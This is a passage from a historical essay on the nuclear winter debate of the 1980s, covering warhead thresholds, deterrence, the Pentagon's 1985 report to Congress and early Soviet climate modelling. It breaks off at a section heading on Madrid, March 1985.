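Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, however, did not clearly distinguish explosions over cities, where a few hundred might be enough, from powerful explosions on the ground, where it would take 2,000 to 3,000. The higher range applies to a strike mainly on silos, and the smallest strike in his estimate barely reaches it. He was more careful in the body of the article than the phrase "national suicide" suggests, writing that such an attack would certainly come close to the threshold and might far exceed it.

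Sagan relied on fires to put the strike well over the threshold. Farmland and brush surround many American silos, and other military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, lie near forests or cities. Small and Bush's 1985 estimate that explosions away from cities would burn far less vegetation weakened the argument about vegetation fires, but bombs on a headquarters or an airfield at the edge of a city could still set the city alight. Without such fires, the main danger to the attacker would be the dust.

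In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), Thompson and Schneider rejected the idea of a sharp threshold. When Sagan defended it in a letter to *Foreign Affairs* that autumn, they replied that the cooling would vary too much from place to place, and depend too much on the choice of targets, for any one number of warheads to separate mild effects from severe ones. But Sagan wanted arsenals below the level at which a nuclear winter was even conceivable, because nobody could predict what an irrational leader would target. In 1983 he had already advised governments to assume a threshold lower than the bottom of his range.

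Thompson and Schneider had the stronger scientific argument in this exchange, but there is still a case for smaller arsenals if the harm increases gradually. If there were a sharp threshold at 1,000 warheads, cutting the total from 18,000 to 9,000 would not reduce the harm to the climate. If the harm increases gradually, even cuts that leave more than 1,000 warheads may help, and so may leaving cities off the target list. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, an essay from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warn that trying to make nuclear winter impossible might distract governments from more achievable steps to make it less severe.

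Researchers have not settled on a number either. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) proposed a limit of about 50 weapons worldwide, a tenth of the lowest figure in Sagan's range.

### Attacks designed to make less smoke

Armies in the First World War had dealt with blowback from gas by changing how they delivered it. Sagan described how nuclear planners could try something similar. The new American Pershing II missile reportedly had a probable error of about 40 metres, and he expected intercontinental missiles to become as accurate. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres into the ground before exploding would dig a crater about 60 metres across. Warheads of one to ten kilotons could therefore destroy even a hardened silo, which at the time required hundreds of kilotons.

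Burrowing warheads would start few fires and send little dust into the stratosphere. Sagan thought that exploding several thousand at once might not cause a nuclear winter. He called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because they would reduce the attacker's self-harm without reducing its gain. Publicising nuclear winter could encourage governments to build weapons that made a first strike more attractive.

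Sagan objected that burrowing warheads could not reach submarines, so the attacker would still face retaliation. The enemy might also take them as a sign that an attack was coming and respond by building missile defences. The change would take years, during which there would be enough new warheads to alarm the other side and enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan thought the superpowers could introduce burrowing warheads more safely after cutting the number of larger warheads below the threshold for nuclear winter, but by then they would already have carried out the disarmament he wanted.

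Philip Romero of RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US armed forces, considered how planners would adapt if their leaders took nuclear winter seriously. His paper, *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy* (Romero, 1984), did not try to judge the science. He expected that planners would first stop assigning their reserve forces to attack cities and make each phase of a nuclear campaign much smaller, so that a war would last longer. Later, each side might move its forces to places where attacking them would produce more smoke, and the other would look for ways round this. In the long term, low-yield earth-penetrating warheads could make it possible to fight a nuclear war without causing a nuclear winter.

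In Romero's account, the danger of self-harm changes how a government would fight but does not persuade it to give up the weapons. He also thought that many of these changes would come anyway, because missiles were already becoming more accurate and warheads smaller. This makes the influence of nuclear winter hard to detect. Looking back, Scouras and his colleagues also attribute the superpowers' reductions in warhead size and in the number of available warheads to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War. As far as they could tell, no nuclear state had changed its war plans to take account of nuclear winter.

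An American strategist had proposed treaties that would ban warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons and forbid attacks on cities. Sagan replied that a limit on yield would protect the ozone layer but would not by itself prevent a climatic catastrophe. A ban on aiming at cities would deal with the main source of smoke, but nobody could enforce it. Inspectors might check the target coordinates stored in a missile, but its crew could change them to a city's an hour after the inspectors left. He still saw some merit in an unenforceable promise, if both sides recognised that attacking cities was against their own interests.

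An attacker might also launch a large attack that stayed just below the threshold, hoping the victim would not dare to add more smoke by retaliating. Sagan answered that such an attack could not disarm either superpower, because each had too many targets. The victim could retaliate at once against a few cities, or wait several months for the air to clear and then retaliate massively. The fixed nuclear forces of Britain, France or China were small enough for an attacker to destroy without causing a climatic catastrophe, but British and French submarines would survive.

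### The two effects on deterrence

Nuclear winter can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. It adds to the punishment for starting a nuclear war, because the attacker suffers even if the victim's weapons fail or its leaders are dead or lose their nerve. But the victim would also harm itself by retaliating. If the attacker expects the victim to hold back for that reason, the threat of retaliation becomes less believable and deterrence weakens. Such restraint is called self-deterrence, and it can affect a country that wants only to defend itself as much as one planning an attack.

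A country that has been attacked has more climatic reason not to retaliate when it still has more to lose. After an attack with thousands of warheads, the sky might already be almost dark and more smoke would mainly make the darkness last longer, so the country would have relatively little climatic reason to spare its attacker. After a limited attack, or an invasion without nuclear weapons, it would still have its harvests and most of its cities. Threats to answer smaller provocations with a large nuclear attack therefore lose the most credibility.

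The United States had threatened to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet conventional forces were about to overrun its allies in Western Europe, a policy known as extended deterrence. The allies had long wondered whether an American president would risk New York to save Bonn. In *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, also written for RAND, Gertler (1985) pointed out that nuclear winter gave them another reason for doubt. Gertler added that the United States might need to intervene more in other nuclear-capable countries to keep the peace, since a war between them could damage the American climate.

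People who accepted the same climate results disagreed about smaller nuclear weapons. In *Really Cold War*, a February 1984 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Weiner argued that if a first strike was suicidal, the United States no longer needed forces able to survive one and retaliate. He also argued that the country could now threaten more credibly to use small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield, because neither side would let the fighting approach the threshold for nuclear winter. Gertler expected the distinction between battlefield weapons and larger ones to disappear. He thought nuclear winter might force the United States to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and cause less blast and fire.

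Weiner's confidence about small weapons is hard to defend. Sagan, whose work he relied on, thought it almost impossible to contain a small nuclear war, because communications would fail and frightened people would have only minutes to decide. Scouras and his colleagues see Weiner's reasoning more as a danger than as advice. If both sides fear nuclear winter and each knows that the other does, a large war becomes less likely. But leaders may then feel safer about using one or two weapons, which could still start a large war.

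The same essay argues that if only one side fears nuclear winter, that side is less willing to attack but also less likely to retaliate, and an opponent who notices this can take greater risks in a crisis. Each government therefore benefits if the other fears nuclear winter and it does not, or at least appears not to. In these situations, beliefs about the climate matter more than the climate itself. Sagan had accepted part of this in 1983 when he wrote that a doomsday machine is useless if the enemy does not know about it, but he assumed that both governments would soon learn of the research and believe it. Weiner also conceded that Soviet leaders would have to accept the findings before the United States could safely change its strategy.

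A weapon can even become more valuable to own because using it would harm the user. Sagan mentioned that a country might move its missiles into cities and forests, so that anyone who attacked them would set off a climatic catastrophe. He also mentioned that a country with a small arsenal might expand it to 500 or 2,000 warheads so that the great powers would take it seriously. He considered such plans desperate and expected governments to reject them as too dangerous.

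### Cutting arsenals below the threshold

Sagan estimated that the American arsenal crossed the threshold in about 1953 and the Soviet arsenal in about 1966. He noted that officials in the 1950s and 1960s had publicly described arsenals of around a thousand warheads as enough to deter an attack, and he thought that considerably fewer would now be enough. Governments could therefore keep nuclear deterrence while making a nuclear winter very unlikely.

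He compared several proposals for reducing the arsenals. One plan, associated with Representative Albert Gore, would let each side modernise its missiles if it retired additional warheads in return. At the rate Gore proposed, the combined arsenals would not fall below the threshold until about 2020. The diplomat George Kennan wanted to halve the arsenals quickly as a first step. Continued cuts on roughly that scale could bring them below the threshold by 2000.

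If fear of self-harm discourages a first strike, cutting arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter would remove that fear, because a government could then destroy its enemy's remaining missiles without ruining its own harvest. *Nuclear Winter* (US General Accounting Office, 1986), a report by Congress's auditors, noted that some analysts thought massive cuts could be destabilising.

Sagan expected governments to become more reluctant to disarm once an attack below the threshold could destroy almost all their silos. To address this, he proposed keeping some weapons that an enemy could not find, such as those on submarines, and replacing multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones.

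Limiting each missile to one warhead makes a successful first strike harder. Suppose each side has 200 missiles in silos and needs two or three warheads to destroy each of the other side's silos. With one warhead per missile, an attacker has 200 warheads but needs 400 to 600. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 200 silos using only 40 to 60 of its missiles and keep the rest in reserve. At these levels, the protection against a first strike comes from weapons that would survive it, as it did before anyone knew about nuclear winter.

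Some people thought the danger strengthened the case for the missile defences that President Ronald Reagan had proposed in March 1983, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Sagan disagreed. Optimistic estimates had 5 to 30 per cent of the attacking warheads getting through, and he considered 50 to 99 per cent more realistic. If the superpowers fired all 18,000 strategic warheads, even 5 per cent would be 900, within his threshold range. The enemy would probably also build more warheads to overcome the defences. Attackers could set warheads to explode when intercepted, which could start fires in nearby cities and forests if it happened near the ground.

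### Which conclusions needed a severe winter

The claim that a first strike would be suicidal even without retaliation depended on the most severe estimates of cooling. Thompson and Schneider found milder cooling even for a war in which both sides fired and many cities burned. A one-sided attack, mainly on silos, would probably make much less smoke. By 1986 there was good reason to think an attacker would seriously harm itself, but the case that it would certainly destroy itself had become weak.

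Serious harm could still outweigh any gain. In the 1986 correspondence, Turco wrote that a summer cooling of only 5 to 10°C would cause severe problems for farmers. George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a term, and that concern about the climate was distracting people from the much greater direct effects of nuclear war. Thompson and Schneider did not go that far. They replied that the model's cooling of 3.5°C in the northern tropics and subtropics looked mild but might disrupt the monsoon and cause mass starvation.

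The size of a safe arsenal also depended on how much cooling a given number of explosions would cause. In 1990 Sagan and Turco were still willing to revise their policy if the science changed. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (Rueter and Kalil, 1991) quotes them as writing that governments should move quickly to abolition if the threshold turned out to be about a hundred weapons on each side.

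Other conclusions do not depend on a severe winter. Countries with no part in the war could lose their food supply through modest cooling or because North America stopped exporting grain. Planners had strong reasons to spare cities, since attacking them could kill hundreds of millions of people even without climatic effects. The risk of accidents and misjudgements was a reason to reduce arsenals long before TTAPS. Thompson and Schneider thought their results had greatly weakened the case for drastic cuts based on nuclear winter alone, but the results did not affect these older reasons.

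Nuclear winter's effect on deterrence depends on what leaders believe about the cooling. If they believe nuclear war is already so terrible that a ruined climate would make no difference, the prospect of nuclear winter will not deter them any further. Scouras and his colleagues find this view illogical, because billions of deaths are far worse than hundreds of millions, but they accept that nuclear winter adds no deterrence for strategists who hold it.

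Few strategists changed their minds because of nuclear winter. Theodore Rueter and Thomas Kalil, who reviewed the debate for the journal *World Politics*, found that both hawks and doves used the research to support policies they already favoured. Hawks called for limited nuclear attacks, newer weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defences. Doves argued for arms control, disarmament, or a strategy that relied only on the threat of mutual destruction. Ideology was part of the reason, as Rueter and Kalil argue, but the findings were also consistent with both responses, because a government can reduce self-harm either by having fewer weapons or by having weapons that make less smoke.

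Rueter and Kalil thought more highly of a third group, the "pragmatic Center", whose members treated the problem more flexibly. They also noticed that several prominent books on nuclear strategy and defence policy from 1989 and 1990 did not discuss nuclear winter.

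## How American officials responded, 1983 to 1988

The danger from smoke surprised American experts on the effects of nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons said that the Defense Department and scientists in general ought to be "a bit chagrined" at having missed it. Burr (2024) quotes the remark in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute. He also reports that Pollack and Toon faced some pressure at NASA not to present their results.

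In August 1983, four months before the TTAPS paper appeared in *Science*, scientists at the government's Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory finished an internal study with similar results. They calculated that smoke from a 5,300-megaton war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight at the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90 per cent or more. Land would cool by 5 to 10°C on average and by as much as 30°C in places. They warned that their model cleared smoke from the air at the normal rate, which they knew was wrong for such a disturbed atmosphere. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, was by then promoting missile defence and wanted to refute the TTAPS findings. He criticised them in *Nature* in 1984, but also wrote that nobody had excluded the possibility of a nuclear winter.

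### The Defense Nuclear Agency's briefing, February 1984

The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, was at first reluctant to pay for large-scale research. By February 1984 it had a programme, which its coordinator, Peter Lunn, described in a set of briefing charts. His summary chart, in *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, lists "very large uncertainties in critical parameters" and "serious potential for severe consequences" for the weather and climate. A diagram of smoke and dust in the atmosphere is labelled "atmospheric trauma". Lunn expected research to reduce the uncertainties but not to solve every problem.

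The sums were small. For the fiscal year 1984 the agency listed $335,000 of new or redirected work:

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's Langley centre | $100,000 | How smoke spreads across a region |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | $75,000 | Chemistry and heat balance |
| Palomar Corporation | $70,000 | Policy implications |
| SAI, a contractor | $50,000 | Amounts of smoke and dust |
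| Los Alamos laboratory | $40,000 | How smoke spreads around the world |

Supporting work included $350,000 for estimates of dust and smoke and $200,000 for a study of the "Soviet view" of nuclear winter. The agency was spending almost three times as much on the Soviet study as on the implications for American policy. It planned to spend another $400,000 to $600,000 that year and $1 million to $2 million the next, mostly on research into fires and the movement of smoke. These were the right subjects because the amount of smoke was the weakest part of the TTAPS calculation.

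### The interagency research programme

In February 1984, President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, asked for a government-wide research plan. The National Climate Program Office led the drafting. Its committee included Pollack, Toon and Birks, who later disagreed in public with another member, Starley Thompson. Michael MacCracken of Livermore also served on the committee.

According to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation were already spending a combined $3.5 million a year on nuclear winter research. The committee discussed adding as much as $50 million over five years, and its options for 1986 ranged from no increase to an extra $10.5 million. After a long review, the White House settled on an extra $2 million, which the agencies had to take from their other work. The plan made no commitment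 beyond the first year.

Flying instruments through the smoke of a single large fire cost between $400,000 and $1 million, so the whole increase would have paid for measuring only two to five fires. The plan left out the effects on crops and ecosystems, which White House officials considered secondary. None of the options the auditors list for 1986 added money for target data or policy studies.

White House officials wanted to settle the physics before discussing policy, and one of them told the auditors that policy assessments were four to six years away. That order made sense if the physics could be settled, but Romero had predicted in 1984 that further research would probably both confirm and contradict the original findings without resolving the matter. The government also cited uncertainty as its reason to wait while spending too little to reduce it quickly.

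### Reagan's remarks

Reagan was more willing than many of his officials to talk about nuclear winter. On 14 February 1984 he told Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that it was "theoretically possible", according to the American record of their meeting. On 11 February 1985, in a remark included in Retro Report's documentary about nuclear winter, he said publicly that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would have no winner because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". As quoted on the website Quotewise, he went on to describe a volcanic eruption in the early nineteenth century that was followed by a year without a summer, with snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that.

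Reagan did not conclude that the United States had too many weapons. In an interview the same day (the Reagan Library has a transcript), he agreed that the country was militarily weaker than the Soviet Union and pointed out that it had fewer warheads than in 1967. His remarks show that he knew of the idea and took it seriously, but they are not evidence that he ordered anyone to act on it.

### The report that Congress required

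In 1984 Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to report on nuclear winter by 1 March 1985. The law asked for a review of the science and a "thorough evaluation" of what it meant for strategy, targeting, procurement, arms control and civil defence. It also asked how the Pentagon would build the results into its policies and how the Soviet Union was using the research.

*The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985) accepted the basic physics of smoke and dust and said that a major nuclear war might lower temperatures over at least the northern mid-latitudes. On 2 March NBC News reported that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid.

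Weinberger did not accept any estimate of the size of the effect. He wrote that nobody could predict "even in gross terms" how far temperatures would fall, for how long or where, or whether the cold would matter as much as the blast and radioactivity. The Defense Science Board's task force, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought that existing knowledge could not rule out either a war with no long-term climatic effect or one followed by months below freezing.

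Most of his technical criticism concerned TTAPS. The group had used average values for fuel and smoke instead of examining particular targets, and he repeated the familiar objection that their model lacked oceans. He added that a simple model was still a valuable research tool.

His most striking figure came from Small and Bush's Pentagon-funded study of fires outside cities. For 3,500 hypothetical targets at specific locations, they worked out each month's usual weather, the area that would catch fire, the vegetation and how far the fire would spread. They found less smoke than TTAPS had assumed for comparable fires, by a factor of over 30 in July and almost 300 in January.

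These factors apply only to countryside. In the TTAPS baseline war, cities and suburbs produced about 137 million of the 225 million tons of smoke. Dividing the rest by 30 still leaves a total of about 140 million tons, more than the 100 million that Sagan associated with severe effects. For a strike on missile silos in open country, however, the correction could remove most of the smoke. It therefore weakened Sagan's claim that a first strike would be suicidal more than it weakened the claim that a general nuclear war would cause severe cooling.

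### Deterrence and weapons

Weinberger wrote that the possibility of climatic effects could only "strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, which was to prevent nuclear war. The United States pursued this goal through deterrence, arms control and the new Strategic Defense Initiative, all of which he judged "fundamentally sound".

Weinberger argued that American forces were already changing in ways that would reduce smoke. Over about twenty years the number of weapons in the stockpile had fallen by some 30 per cent and their total yield by almost three-quarters. Newer weapons were more accurate and needed less explosive power, and conventional weapons were replacing some nuclear ones. Old missiles such as the Titan, which might have a greater effect on the climate, were going out of service. In the longer term, earth-penetrating warheads might start fewer fires. He also used the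 argument against proposals to freeze nuclear arsenals, because a freeze would stop the replacement of older weapons by more accurate ones.

He also said that the United States did not target population, and that studies based on assumed attacks on cities would distort the analysis. The auditors noticed that the Pentagon's answer did not cover how many military and industrial targets inside cities American warheads would hit.

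Weinberger refused to rely on fear of a climatic disaster to deter Soviet leaders, though some people had argued that it would and that the United States could therefore relax its efforts. Washington could not be sure that Soviet leaders expected such a disaster from every attack it might need to deter, or predict how that belief would affect them in a crisis. He regarded the Soviet scientists' work on the subject as largely propaganda, so it did not reassure him. His refusal to depend on Soviet fear is the soundest part of his case, because if the United States gave up survivable forces and Soviet leaders turned out not to fear the smoke, little would be left to deter an attack.

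Weinberger said almost nothing in his argument about the harm the United States might do to itself. He considered whether smoke would deter Soviet leaders, but he did not estimate what American warheads exploding in the Soviet Union would do to American harvests, or discuss whether that damage might make a president hesitate to retaliate. Two months earlier, Gertler had recommended in a RAND paper that leaders have an estimate of the "boomerang effect" of each use of nuclear weapons before ordering it.

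### Nuclear winter as an argument for missile defence

The Reagan administration had proposed limiting each side to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, a cut of about a third. Weinberger conceded that the cuts possible in the near future would do little to lessen the consequences of a war in which both sides fired most of their remaining weapons. Sagan had reasoned in much the same way and called for far deeper cuts, but Weinberger turned to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

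He claimed that even a single-layer defence might reduce the atmospheric effects more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. It could also make an attack less likely, because Soviet planners would not know which warheads would get through. He hoped defences would eventually make nuclear weapons obsolete and so remove the danger of an environmental disaster.

In 1985 SDI was a research programme, and Weinberger did not estimate what share of warheads it would stop. By a rough calculation, it would have had to stop two-thirds of Soviet warheads to reduce the number of explosions as much as cutting both arsenals by a third. A cut of a third to 5,000 implies that each side started with about 7,500 warheads. If both sides made the cut and then fired everything, 10,000 warheads would explode. If neither made the cut and only the United States had a defence, all 7,500 American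 warheads could still explode in the Soviet Union, so the defence would have to stop 5,000 of the 7,500 Soviet warheads to bring the total down to 10,000. The Soviet countermeasures that Sagan had described would raise the required share.

An American defence would also not reduce the smoke from Soviet cities set on fire by American weapons. Even if it protected American cities from Soviet warheads, American farms would still be exposed to that smoke.

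### Caution or absorption

Senator William Cohen, the requirement's main sponsor in the Senate, doubted that the Pentagon could have made the evaluation he wanted in 17 pages. Keyworth, who served in the same administration as Weinberger, called the report "mostly mush". Representative Timothy Wirth drew the opposite conclusion from Weinberger's, saying that nuclear winter was a reason to build fewer weapons. Congress ordered a second report for March 1986. The Pentagon produced one that year, but leading senators found it inadequate too. According to Burr, the second report is not publicly available.

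Weinberger's caution about the science was justified. Three months earlier the National Research Council had also been unable to say how severe the cooling would be, and the auditors agreed in 1986 that the theory was plausible but full of uncertainties. In May 1985 MacCracken reported that three-dimensional models showed large falls in temperature in several regions but not the long deep freeze in TTAPS. He thought scientists needed to do much more work before they could say whether substantial cooling was likely or only a remote possibility. Thompson and Schneider's milder results the following year supported his criticism of the TTAPS model. Weinberger did not dismiss the whole idea, although some in the administration wanted to.

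There was also a reasonable argument against changing weapons too soon. Exploding warheads closer to the ground might start fewer fires, but it would produce more fallout. Planners did not know how serious the fires' effect on the climate would be, so they could not tell whether starting fewer fires would justify the additional fallout.

The case that the Pentagon simply absorbed the finding into its existing plans rests on how Weinberger used the uncertainty. He considered the science too weak to justify a new policy, yet he wrote that the possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency" to weapons programmes the administration already wanted. He acknowledged that these policies began before anyone was studying the problem. In his preface he recalled earlier scares about global effects and said that each had led to the same conclusion, that the basic policy would remain sound even if the effect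 were very widespread and very severe. On that reasoning, no climate research, however good, could have changed the basic policy.

Uncertainty was also a poor reason to avoid the targeting question, since even a modest chance of disaster can outweigh the gain from an attack. The Pentagon knew its own targets and needed no climate model to make a first estimate of the fuel around them. Small and Bush had done something similar for hypothetical rural targets, and Livermore and the Defense Nuclear Agency were starting to examine target scenarios in detail, so the work was possible. Weinberger's report to Congress nevertheless included no such estimate for American war plans.

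Weinberger was candid about the science but treated the policy question as already answered. The law required a full evaluation, which might well have supported deterrence, but he mostly listed programmes and gave a new reason for each.

### The contractor's report, 1985

The Defense Nuclear Agency paid the $70,000 it had set aside for policy implications to Palomar Corporation, a consulting firm. Palomar delivered a 73-page study in the summer of 1985, and the *Los Angeles Times* obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. The newspaper's *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, published that September, describes an analysis much closer to what Congress had wanted.

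The consultants found that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust a target or warhead would create when they prepared detailed attacks. Like Sagan, they thought nuclear winter might discourage a first strike, but they saw that it could also make a different kind of attack more attractive. Destroying an enemy's missile force takes thousands of warheads, while a "decapitating" attack on its command centres takes far fewer and would probably raise less smoke. The United States might therefore need stronger protection for its own command centres. A shift towards decapitating attacks would be worrying because a country that has lost its leaders may find it hard to stop a war. The consultants added that smoke and dust in the upper air could make it harder to assess damage and end the fighting.

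The consultants also considered the harm that American weapons could do to the United States itself. The country had plans for limited nuclear attacks, meant to give a president choices short of all-out war. If such an attack could cause a severe nuclear winter at home, even with no explosions on American soil, threats to carry it out might lose credibility, and the weapons would then be less worth having. Soviet threats to use the SS-18, a missile with ten warheads, might likewise no longer be believable in a crisis. If only an enormous war could cause a nuclear winter, the consultants thought the effect would matter little to planners, because the immediate destruction would already be so great.

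Some of their conclusions went against the administration's programmes. They suggested that small missiles with a single low-yield warhead might be more useful than the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads. They also warned that smoke and dust could interfere with the optical sensors of a missile defence. SDI might prevent a nuclear winter by destroying warheads, or make one more likely if the attacked country then retaliated massively.

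A spokeswoman for the agency said the study did not represent official policy but officials would consider it along with other information. The auditors reported in 1986 that the Defense Department did not regard the study, or a similar one from the Air Force's university, as a basis for action.

### Civil defence and food

The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for civil defence, told Weinberger that it could not develop cost-effective policies, or change its existing ones, until scientists knew more about the climate. In September 1985 its spokesman admitted that it had "not gone into the long-range implications".

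Existing plans relied on moving people out of cities and sheltering them for days or weeks. The Palomar consultants pointed out that evacuees might instead need food, fuel, water and protection from the cold for months, and that moving to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances. They thought preparations on this scale would be difficult but possible. Others told the auditors that planning for a nuclear winter was unrealistic because the country did not protect its population even from the immediate effects of an attack. The agency's decision is understandable, but extra food stores would have been useful after almost any nuclear war, so the case for them did not depend on predicting the temperature exactly.

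A report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense*, took a calmer view. It identified food production as the main thing at risk, but treated the loss of a year's crops as a danger planners already expected from nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union each had at least a year's food in reserve, though both would struggle to distribute it. The Soviet Union would probably suffer more because it lay farther north and its farms were less productive.

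Government and university agricultural scientists reached a bleaker conclusion in 1988. The Department of Agriculture wanted an independent check on the second volume of the SCOPE study, which dealt with farming and ecology. The Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination, under the White House science office, formed a panel that ran new computer simulations of maize and soybean growth. The committee's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988) broadly supports SCOPE. If temperatures fell by 5 to 15°C even briefly, crops in the northern mid-latitudes could fail completely or almost completely for at least one season. A month-long fall of 15°C during the growing season would probably destroy the whole crop as far south as 36°N, about the latitude of Tennessee.

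The panel thought SCOPE's worst case might be "a gross underestimation" of the harm to people, mainly because modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser, irrigation, transport and working markets. A nuclear war could destroy these and bring American food production close to zero even if the climate did not change. For a country under attack, the smoke might therefore add less harm than the temperature figures suggest. An attacker that escaped retaliation would still have its fuel and railways, so the simulations of cold and darkness are the better guide to the harm it would do to itself. Even the average summer cooling in Thompson and Schneider's milder model was well within the range that worried the panel. The panel cautioned, however, that it had used the crop models outside the conditions in which researchers had tested them.

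William Graham, by then Reagan's science adviser, sent the review to the Department of Agriculture in March 1988 with a covering letter. He accepted that the panel had found SCOPE's methods sound, but wrote that this did not amount to endorsing SCOPE's conclusions. He added that scientists had since found faults in the data behind those conclusions and revised them. Burr found no sign that the White House publicised the review, and it received no public attention at the time.

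### Targets and weapons

Neither the auditors nor Burr found any American decision about targets or weapons that had changed because of nuclear winter. In 1986 an official on the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs told the auditors that the staff had issued no new guidance in response to it and planned none. Officials elsewhere in the Pentagon and the armed services were well aware of the subject but had no plans to act on it. The White House science office objected that discussing policy at all gave the theory more credit than it deserved. The auditors disagreed and kept the discussion in their report.

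The changes that reduced the likely smoke, such as the long fall in yields, had other causes. In April 1983, before the TTAPS paper appeared, a presidential commission recommended a small single-warhead missile because such missiles would make less tempting targets. A serious effort to reduce the number of weapons in American war plans, and the destruction they would cause, began only in the late 1980s, and Burr does not attribute it to nuclear winter. Much of the planning remains secret, so researchers may still discover some smaller adjustment.

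The Joint Chiefs official also told the auditors that target planners counted only the damage from blast. The physicist Harold Brode had argued since at least 1981 that this was a mistake. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fire had done more damage than blast, and planners who ignored it might send far more warheads than they needed. By the late 1980s Brode had models that could predict fire damage for target planning, and he discussed them at length with officials at the Pentagon and at the Air Force's nuclear headquarters in Omaha. The officials rejected the models, partly to save money but mainly because they could meet their damage goals by counting blast alone. Without a standard estimate of what each warhead would burn, planners had no routine way to estimate the smoke or the harm it might do to the United States.

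## How Soviet officials and scientists responded, 1983 to 1987

American intelligence analysts shared Weinberger's view that the Soviet Union was using nuclear winter as propaganda. But Soviet officials could have publicised the danger for political reasons and also believed in it.

### Velikhov and the Computing Centre

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the main promoter of the Soviet research. He directed the Soviet effort to build supercomputers and often attended international conferences. A secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), concludes that he probably heard about nuclear winter at one of them and saw that it could serve both Soviet computing and the campaign against the "arms race". In 1983 he gave the subject to the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow.

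The centre already had people who could do the work. Its deputy director, Nikita Moiseev, hoped to model the whole biosphere. Tarko recalls in *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter* that Moiseev set up separate climate and ecology divisions in the late 1970s. Vladimir Aleksandrov built the climate model, and Tarko built the ecological model.

Within four months of the April 1983 review of the draft TTAPS paper, the Computing Centre had printed a report in English for a seminar at Erice, in Sicily. The CIA analysts thought such work would normally take years in the Soviet Union, where computers were slow and even computer paper was scarce. They credited Velikhov with finding the resources, but thought the speed was possible mainly because Aleksandrov had already brought home an American climate model.

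In May 1983, while this work was under way, more than 500 Soviet scientists attended a conference in Moscow on preventing nuclear war. Boris Ponomarev, a candidate member of the Politburo, told them to publicise the consequences of nuclear war and to attack the idea that it could be limited. He also told them to oppose anyone in the peace movement who blamed both superpowers equally. The conference set up a committee of scientists against the nuclear threat, chaired by Velikhov.

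Gouré (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, calls Ponomarev's instructions "marching orders". The instructions are good evidence of a political campaign, but weaker evidence that the party had already chosen nuclear winter as its theme. Ponomarev spoke only of a threat to civilisation, and just one paper at the conference dealt specifically with the climate.

### Aleksandrov and the American model

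Aleksandrov had trained in physics and computing. In 1976 his superiors told him to move from gas dynamics to climatology, and two years later he went to the United States under an exchange agreement. According to Revkin's *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov* (1986), he spent two weeks at Oregon State University studying a fairly simple model of the global atmosphere, and seven months at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. There he learned to use a Cray-1A supercomputer and used the centre's machines for more than 120 hours. American colleagues supervised him throughout.

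Aleksandrov did the nuclear winter calculations in Moscow on a Soviet BESM-6, with a simplified version of an American model from 1971. Simulating one year took 40 hours. He estimated that a Cray would have needed about eight minutes.

The first Soviet calculations contained a serious error. The optical depth in TTAPS included both the light that smoke and dust scattered and the light they absorbed, but Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov treated all of it as absorption. This mistake alone made the smoke almost three times too absorbent, according to the National Research Council's figures. The CIA analysts thought the result was equivalent to about 700 million tons of smoke in the air. Michael MacCracken of Livermore estimated about 1,000 million tons, compared with 225 million in the TTAPS baseline.

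Western scientists pointed out the error, and the analysts reported that Soviet scientists admitted it in private. Stenchikov and an East German colleague, Peter Carl, corrected it in 1985 by lowering the optical depth from 7 to 2.2. With the sun overhead, an optical depth of 7 lets through less than 0.1 per cent of direct sunlight, while 2.2 lets through about 11 per cent. Gouré found in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) that other Soviet writers ignored the correction and kept citing the 1983 results.

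Tarko writes that Aleksandrov and other climate scientists agreed in early 1983 on a common scenario for the amount, height and particle size of the smoke. The Soviet team did its own calculations using these shared inputs, though Tarko still maintains that Soviet and American scientists reached their forecasts independently.

### Madrid, March 1985

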